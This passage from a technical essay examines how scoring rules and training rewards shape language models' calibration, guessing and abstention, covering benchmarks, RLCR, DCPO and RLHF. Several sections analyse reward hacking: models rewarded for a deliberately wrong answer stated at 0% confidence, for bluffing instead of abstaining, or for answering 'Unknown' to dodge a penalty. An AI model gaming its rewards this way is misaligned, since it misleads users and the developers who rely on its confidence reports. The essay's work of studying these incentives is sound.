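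However, a penalty can't make a model's answers consistent with one another. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one will win. When asked about each ticket separately, a model should be 99% sure that that ticket will lose. With a penalty of 9, its best policy is to answer "it will lose" every time, although one of the 100 answers must be false. At that penalty, a model that asserts nine or fewer claims that can't all be true is certain to score below zero, but this isn't guaranteed with ten or more. The dominance theorem, by contrast, covers credences in any finite list of claims.

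Long answers raise a related problem. If a model writes a biography with 20 independent claims and is 95% sure of each, every claim passes a threshold of 0.9, but the whole biography has only about a 36% chance of being free of errors. Kalai and colleagues note that degrees of error would be more natural, but suggest counting a response with any falsehood as an error. With the penalty still at 9, that rule gives the model a reason to refuse the whole task, whereas scoring each claim separately would give it a reason to write all 20.

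### How common is binary grading?

The guessing result applies directly to training with a binary reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that it also applies to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. They examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards as of mid-2025. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch passes a set of tests.

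The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user. "I don't know" might well get a 3 or 4. Language model graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, which rewards bluffing even more.

The survey shows that the incentive is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much the incentive affects the models that developers release. Two OpenAI models show how it can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, even though it made far more errors. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%.

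Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook the other model, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about one in ten of its extra answers was right. Before the change, it had apparently been abstaining mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly.

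### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if its text includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. In early 2026 they used SimpleQA to test whether such questions would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

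The table shows average scores for four frontier models of the time. Each cell gives the score without the consistency check, then the score with it. All the changes are statistically significant.

| Model | Rule unstated, $L=0$ | Rule unstated, $L=1$ | Rule stated, $L=0$ | Rule stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
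| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two thirds of these two models' errors.

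With the rule stated, the check helped every model at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. A well-calibrated model that answered only when its confidence was above the threshold would have scored above zero. The models generally responded to the rule by abstaining more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often.

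Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The improvement in that column therefore comes from a different procedure from the one that lowered accuracy in the first column. An unstated penalty of 1 was also enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models, so the experiment provides more direct evidence for penalising errors than for announcing the penalty.

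Graders should have a reason to announce the grading rule, and the main one is that a model can't adapt to a rule it doesn't know. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so its ordinary accuracy had partly reflected how willing it was to guess. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, a cautious model can score best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, but a model that is told the penalty can adjust to it and score best under any of them. The researchers didn't train any models, so the experiment can't show whether training on stated penalties would teach models to abstain when they should.

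### What one threshold reveals, and what many reveal

With a threshold of 0.75, a model's choice to answer or abstain shows at most whether its credence is above or below 75%. A model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both maximize their expected score by answering, and both earn the same score if they are right. A single threshold therefore doesn't reward a model for distinguishing these two states, so a score based on it isn't strictly proper for credences.

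Asking the same question at many thresholds can reveal more. Suppose an examiner picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1, announces it, and gives credit of $t$ for abstaining. If a model answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains above it, its average reward is

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = 1 - \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \quad\text{if the answer is right},$$

$$\int_q^1 t\,dt = \frac12 - \frac{q^2}{2} \quad\text{if it is wrong}.$$

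Apart from constants the model can't affect, this is minus half the Brier score. The model therefore does best by stopping answering where $t$ reaches its credence, just as it would do best under a Brier penalty by reporting that credence. This is Schervish's construction of a proper score from many decisions, with test questions as the decisions.

The average also depends on how the examiner writes the rule. At any one threshold, credit for abstaining and a penalty for errors give the same incentive, but on different scales. With penalties, the average reward over random thresholds is $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false confidence far more. A model that answers wrongly at every threshold up to 99% averages 0.49 less than one that always abstains when abstaining earns credit, and 3.6 less when errors are penalized.

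The four thresholds in the experiment can at best show whether a model's credence is below 50%, between 50% and 75%, between 75% and 90%, or above 90%. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without requiring the model to make unnatural statements such as "I'm 1/365 certain". But inferring a credence from the model's choices to answer or abstain assumes that it compares the same credence with every threshold. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often answered or abstained in ways that didn't match their stated confidence.

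### Other ways to credit uncertainty

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty on the final answer ignores how a model spreads its probability. Suppose two models each give 40% to the right option in a multiple-choice question. One gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", while the other gives them 21% and 39%. Burns proposes the Distributional Correctness Score, for which higher is better:

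$$\text{DCS} = (l_c\,p_c - l_w\,P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}}).$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the right option, $P_W$ is the total probability of the wrong options, and $p_{\text{idk}}$ is the probability of "I don't know". The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ set the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. With both weights at 1, the first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12. With these weights, the formula simplifies to $p_c^2 - P_W^2$ if the probabilities add up to 1, so moving probability from wrong options to "I don't know" always raises the score.

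However, the score isn't proper. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of the only other. Its expected score is 0.04 if it reports these probabilities, but 0.20 if it claims certainty in the first option. In general, the model does best by claiming certainty in the leading option when its credence in that option exceeds $l_w/(l_c+l_w)$, and by abstaining completely when its credence is lower. As a training reward, the score would therefore favour the same behaviour as a single error penalty of $L = l_w/l_c$.

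Burns doesn't present it as a way to elicit calibrated probabilities, and it may still help diagnose models that weren't trained on it. Burns tested six models on 12 adapted benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score on any benchmark was only 0.19, from a model that answered 67.8% of the same questions correctly.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) instead tests models on 3,000 questions that they shouldn't be able to answer, or probably can't. The questions are about invented entities, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The paper's Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines how often a model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer.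 Fourteen models scored between 0.31 and 0.81. A model that always says "I don't know" would get full marks on the first two parts, and one that correctly states an obscure fact would lose marks on the first. The quotient is therefore useful only alongside a test of what the model knows. Despite its name, it also doesn't measure whether a model says what it believes.

### How do current models score?

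Benchmarks that penalise errors have become more prominent since the survey. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. According to The Decoder's *Facts benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, only four of the 40 models in an early round scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led that round, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of admitting ignorance.

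Scores are now much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. On an older and generally easier set of questions, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which was 67% for Fable 5.1. But the gap between Fable 5.2's accuracy and its net score implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right.

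Two Gemini 4 models give wrong answers to about 4% of the questions they don't get right, the lowest rate of any model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% on an older set of questions, so the comparison is loose, but the fall is large enough to suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, though. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how far to trust each answer.

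### Who should set the penalty?

Fable 5.2's net score of 67 was calculated with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score roughly −29, although a model that knew about the higher penalty might answer less often. Accuracy alone can't determine which penalty is right. Thomas Kelly pointed out that two people can agree on the evidence, share a credence of 0.65 and still differ over whether to believe a claim, even though both value truth and disvalue error. If one has $R = 2$ and $W = 3$, that person's threshold is 0.6 and believing is right, but if the other has $R = 1$ and $W = 2$, the threshold is about 0.67 and suspending judgment is right.

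The ratio of $W$ to $R$ expresses caution, regardless of how important the question is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person might set $R = 10$ and $W = 20$ for the correct theory of fundamental physics, but $R = 1$ and $W = 2$ for the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park. The threshold is two thirds for both. A developer who used these values as rewards would make the physics questions count more in training without making the model more cautious about them.

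Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on how much harm an error does. Misstating an elevator's capacity, for example, is worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym. But the harm also depends on the application and the user, so for tests they accept a stated penalty, even an arbitrary or random one. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the guidelines don't determine its size either.

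A stated penalty works in a test because the model can read it. Outside tests, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they need the model to be. A model that can only answer or abstain must then apply one threshold, learned in training, to every user. A model that also stated its confidence would avoid this problem, but the developer would need a reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence.

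## Can a proper scoring rule be the reward in reinforcement learning?

A strictly proper scoring rule makes reporting one's true confidence the best policy when someone else chooses the claim. A weather forecaster, for example, has to give a probability of rain tomorrow, however hard it is to predict. But a language model answering a question chooses its own claim and then states its confidence in it. If its only reward is minus the Brier score, it can answer that the capital of France is Madrid, state a confidence of 0% and get a perfect score. A sincere answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.16, even if the model states exactly 80%.

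### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues remove this incentive by adding the binary reward back. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ in it. It earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ minus the expected Brier penalty, $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$:

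$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The theorem has two parts, and both follow from this formula. For any answer, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, a model that states its confidence honestly maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model is trained with RLCR, and its best answer to one question has an 80% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.64 if it states 80% confidence and 0.60 if it states 100%. On a harder question, its best answer has only a 30% chance of being right, and its average reward is 0.09 for stating 30%, −0.16 for 80% and −0.40 for 100%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so giving its best answer with honest confidence is better on both questions. For the same reason, the best policy under RLCR is always to guess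 and state an honest confidence, never to abstain.

The log score fails here because it can reward a surely wrong answer more than one that may be right. If the developer subtracts the log penalty from the binary reward instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A surely wrong answer, reported at 0% confidence, earns 0.

| Chance of being right, honestly stated | Binary reward minus Brier penalty | Binary reward minus log penalty |
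|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the log penalty, a deliberate mistake beats any sincere answer that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

To see why, suppose a model's confidence is already honest and it switches to a slightly likelier answer. Its expected reward changes in proportion to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. (Adjusting the confidence to match makes almost no difference, because it was already at its best value.) So likelier answers earn more only if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Under RLCR the difference is $2q$, which is never negative. With the log penalty, a right answer at 10% confidence earns −1.30 and a wrong one −0.11, and the wrong answer's advantage grows without limit as confidence approaches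 zero. Damani and colleagues extend their theorem to other bounded proper rules, as long as the reward for being right is large enough to outweigh any advantage the rule gives a wrong answer.

Once a model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. Because training compares stated confidence only with results, the $p$ in the theorem is in effect the share of right answers among cases that the model can't tell apart. The theorem therefore establishes that the best policy is calibrated. The best policy is also honest if the model's credence determines the number it states, but that is a further assumption.

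### Results of training with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, in two settings, one with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and the other with 15,000 mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, but left out one or both of the relevant ones in two thirds of cases to make the answers uncertain. They then tested each trained model on similar questions and on several unrelated datasets.

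Their main measure, calibration error, sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share of right answers in each bin.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
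| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with very little loss of accuracy, even on datasets unlike the training data, though the calibration error there was still substantial. However, a model can have a low calibration error without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The model trained with binary rewards got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% almost every time. A model with RLCR's accuracy that gave every answer 62% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier penalty of about 0.24. RLCR's Brier penalty was 0.21, against 0.37 for binary rewards. Most of the improvement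 in Brier penalty therefore came from matching the overall level of confidence to the overall accuracy, and only a little from giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. A second model, trained only to judge the binary-reward model's answers, came close to RLCR, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this approach requires running two models.

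RLCR scores each answer separately, so it encourages coherence only indirectly. When the trained model gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should if only one can be right. On other datasets, the sums often exceeded 1, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Do binary rewards damage calibration?

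The results in the table are mixed. Binary rewards reduced calibration error on questions like those in training, from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and from 0.39 to 0.26 in maths. The models kept claiming near certainty, but they were right more often. On other datasets, calibration error rose in both settings, although accuracy did not fall.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with binary rewards. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Greater accuracy still reduced calibration error across five maths benchmarks, from 0.31 to 0.25 when they measured confidence by token probabilities and from 0.44 to 0.37 when they asked the model to state it. But confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Right answers had higher token probabilities than wrong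 ones in 80% of comparisons before training and 75% after. For stated confidence, the figure fell from 61% to 53%, and guessing would give 50%.

This loss of information is probably the more serious harm. A developer can correct a model that is uniformly 20 points too confident by subtracting 20 points from its stated confidence, but no such correction helps if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

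### Which rewards can a model game?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider every scheme that pays $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. They call a scheme "non-hackable" if higher confidence pays more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong, honest confidence is the best report, and likelier answers earn more at honest confidence. In a weak version of the definition, ties are allowed. Their main theorem, in an equivalent form, is that a scheme meets the weak version exactly when some weight $w(t) \ge 0$ gives

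$$f(q) = f_0 + \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = g_0 - \int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad f_0 \ge g_0.$$

If the weight is positive everywhere, there are no ties.

An abstention threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Each non-hackable reward is therefore equivalent to a mix of tests with different thresholds. Stating a confidence of $q$ counts as answering every test with a threshold below $q$. The developer can add a fixed bonus for right answers, but not for wrong ones. RLCR gives each threshold a weight of $2(1-t)$, so it emphasises low thresholds. Equal weights give a score of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, the same as random error penalties produce.

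Small changes can break the conditions. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty in RLCR, an honest answer earns $p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this scheme and others, and compared accuracy on easy, medium and hard versions of HotpotQA questions:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
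| Binary minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Binary minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Binary minus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty cut correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since the incentive to fail applies only where the model's expected score is low. A model trained with a hackable reward might end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

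The theory predicts incentives better than outcomes. The doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a harder set of maths problems, but had hardly any effect on another set, BigMath. Non-hackable rewards can also lead to poor accuracy. The model trained with equal weights solved 33% of the easy DeepMath problems, against 53% for the model trained with the binary reward. Conversely, the log penalty did no visible damage when scaled by about 0.19. At that size, it gives no incentive to fail while the model's confidence is above 1/203, or about 0.5%.

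A doubled Brier penalty makes a sincere answer worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 50%, just as an error penalty of 1 does. A developer who wants the model to abstain below that threshold might welcome "Unknown" at 0% confidence rather than consider it gaming. But a deliberate falsehood at 0% confidence earns as much as "Unknown", so the reward does not favour the honest form of abstention.

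### Overconfident and underconfident schemes

The same report maximises the expected value of every non-hackable reward, but these rewards differ in how much they penalise departures from it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how much expected reward it loses by saying 50% or 90% instead of 70%. Rewards are scaled so that a right answer given with 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. "Overconfidence-4" is one of a family of schemes that Tan and colleagues designed to penalise overconfidence less.

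| Reward | Loss from saying 50% | Loss from saying 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weights | 0.047 | 0.130 |

If training worked perfectly, every scheme except the first would lead the model to report 70%, and the differences would not matter. Real models make errors, and an uneven penalty should make them err more often in the direction with the smaller penalty. Tan and colleagues found this tendency in three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. More lenient schemes generally produced more overconfidence, with one exception that they attribute to badly formatted answers. A developer can therefore choose among proper rewards to influence which kind of error a model makes, without creating an incentive to misreport.

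### Training the confidence separately

The incentive to fail arises because a single reward depends on both the answer and the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by training only the confidence. The model first answers a question, and the researchers treat that answer as fixed. The model then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and only this number earns a reward, based on the log score. The log score is safe to use here because the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. The researchers clip confidences of 0 and 10 slightly to keep the penalty finite.

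Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 while accuracy stayed at 63%. The share of comparisons in which a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Without further training, calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11, but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

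Ma and colleagues want to train reasoning and confidence at the same time, but argue that a combined reward makes the two goals interfere. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are right more often, a training step that makes right responses more likely tends to raise average confidence, although calibration requires confidence to fall. They prove that under these conditions the directions of steepest improvement for accuracy and calibration conflict. This is compatible with RLCR's theorem, which concerns the best final policy, not how training reaches it. However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when it computes the direction for calibration. Higher accuracy itself improves an overconfident model's calibration, so the real conflict may be weaker.

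RLCR did reduce accuracy in their experiments. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, it cut calibration error from 0.52 to 0.22, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, a loss of about two problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. The average difference over five maths benchmarks was smaller. Accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with binary rewards when the model had to state its confidence. With binary rewards, it was 60.4% when the researchers read confidence from token probabilities instead, so part of the loss may come from asking the model for a number.

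Their own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives the words of the reasoning and answer a binary reward, and separately rewards the stated confidence for matching a target. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the maths benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. When the researchers removed this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258.

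However, DCPO's reward for confidence is not strictly proper. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which averages whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question. Suppose a model is right in 70% of its attempts, can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones, and the average is equally weighted. The target is then about 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. With an absolute difference, the model's best report is the more common target, 85%, whereas with a squared difference it would be 70%. The paper's theorem about calibration assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward used in the paper's experiments. I suspect that DCPO's good results come mainly from the separation, and that a squared difference would work at least as well.

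### Rewards for a whole distribution of answers

A single answer with a confidence leaves out the model's probabilities for other answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to a list of $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If the model honestly reports an answer's probability $p$, that answer adds $p - p(1-p)/K$ to the expected reward. This rises with $p$, so listing the $K$ most likely answers with honest probabilities maximizes the expected reward.

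In one example, a model considers an underweight patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood. It lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, which is more useful to a doctor than tuberculosis alone. On a dataset of medical diagnoses, a model trained this way reached 0.77 coverage of plausible diagnoses using 510 tokens. Sampling three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR reached 0.65 using 1,378 tokens. The accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%, but on programming tasks the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

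If the developer can list every possible answer in advance, a model can assign each one a probability without writing any text. When the developer also knows the right answer, gradient descent can minimise a proper score directly. Sometimes, though, the developer learns only whether the chosen answer was right. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that routes court documents to offices. If the system sends a document to the wrong office, the developer learns that this office was wrong, but not which one was right.

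Reinforcement learning can handle this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to option $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program samples an option according to these probabilities and gives it a reward of $c_i - p_i$. A policy-gradient update then makes the sampled option more probable in proportion to the reward, or less probable if the reward is negative. Averaged over the options, the update is

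$$\sum_i p_i\,(c_i-p_i)\,\frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i} \;=\; \sum_i (c_i-p_i)\,\nabla p_i \;=\; -\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_i (c_i-p_i)^2.$$

The fraction is the gradient of $\log p_i$, the direction that makes option $i$ more probable. The $p_i$ in front cancels the fraction's denominator, and the last step is the chain rule. The sum on the right is the Brier score of the whole distribution, so on average each update moves down half the score's gradient. Computing an update doesn't require knowing which option was right unless that option was sampled.

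The reward $c_i - p_i$ is not a proper score, because someone rewarded this way for stating a probability would always state 0. It still works because the algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number and changes only how often the model picks each option.

Using a proper scoring rule to reward a sampled answer can favor wrong answers. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tried using the Brier score of the sampled option's own probability as the reward. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is right. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, picking the right option earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, while picking the wrong ones earns 0.91 and 0.99. The least likely wrong option earns the most because a low probability for a wrong option is an accurate forecast. In one run, accuracy on questions with an ordered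 scale of answers fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. With only two options, the rewards are always equal, so the model learns nothing. The Brier score works well as an ordinary loss, where training adjusts the forecast directly.

So propriety is a property of the whole training procedure, and a developer can't check it by looking at the reward formula alone.

Reinforcement learning also has no clear advantage when the developer knows the right answers. Yuan tested four methods that learned only from sampled options. On unfamiliar sets of options, none had a lower average calibration error than ordinary cross-entropy training followed by a single adjustment to the overall level of confidence. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that direct training on an objective based on the log score reduced calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points, while policy gradients from sampled answers brought no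 improvement.

The choice of loss matters more when feedback is available only for the chosen options. Yuan used 5,000 recorded decisions to adapt a small model to bank customers' messages. Training only on the successful decisions gave 90.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.078. Training with a Brier loss on the chosen option's probability, which also uses the failures, gave 93.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.025.

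However, a scoring rule can't supply the target. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, train a model of this kind on some questions whose accompanying text lacks the evidence needed to answer them, and they set the target for these questions to an equal probability for every option. That may be sensible, but a rule about what to believe without evidence needs a separate justification.

### Limits of scoring stated confidence

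Like binary rewards, all the rewards for stated confidence discussed here require a grader to judge each answer right or wrong. But a long answer may mix true and false claims, and the grader's mistakes distort the model's stated confidence as well as its answers.

Even with perfect grading, a model may learn its stated confidence separately from whatever guides its answers. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) deliberately build such a system. They freeze the answering model and train added components to predict, before it answers, how likely it is to be right. These components first learn to predict how often the model's sampled answers agree, which requires no answer key. They then train on 1,000 graded questions and reach about 98% of the performance achieved with over 560,000. The resulting confidence estimate helps a user decide whether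 to trust the answer. But the answering model doesn't use the estimate, so the estimate fails one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief.

RLCR could produce a similar split within a single model. Because the model states its confidence after its answer, it might learn that it is usually wrong about obscure people and say "20%" for such questions, without any doubt in its reasoning. It would get the same reward as if the 20% were a credence that had guided its answer.

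Average calibration can also hide large errors. Suppose a model is right about 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and gives 70% confidence every time. If the two subjects are equally common, its overall calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too low in history and 20 points too high in chemistry. RLCR does reward a model for telling the subjects apart, since honest confidence in each gets an average reward of 0.53, compared with 0.49 for 70% confidence every time. But the model may not learn the distinction in training, and the overall calibration error would not reveal the failure. Bani-Harouni and colleagues make a similar point about CommonsenseQA, where calibration error didn't improve even though right answers got more confidence than wrong ones in 64% of comparisons, up from 54%. Developers can find such errors by measuring calibration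 separately for each subject.

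## Where does training on human preferences depart from epistemic utility?

Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a tactful email, has no correct answer to check against, so developers can't use RLCR or similar rewards. They usually use RLHF instead and ask people which of two replies they prefer.

### From preferences to a trained model

The first step is to fit a reward model, which assigns a number $r(y)$ to each possible reply $y$ to a prompt. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for pairwise choices from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ at

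$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Raters should split evenly between two replies with equal rewards. A gap of 1 means 73% prefer the reply with the higher reward, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% do.

The fitting procedure minimises the log penalty of these probabilities over recorded choices. The log score is strictly proper, so with enough data the reward model should predict raters well, provided their preferences fit the formula. But the log score is applied to propositions about what a rater will prefer. As in pretraining, facts affect the result only through what people do. If 73% of raters prefer a reply saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon to one saying that it isn't, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the false reply one point higher.

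The second step trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the model it started as, $\pi_0$. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). With it, the optimum is

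$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing $\pi_0$ in terms of $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant, so developers can fit the language model to the raters' choices directly.

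Real training only approximates this optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

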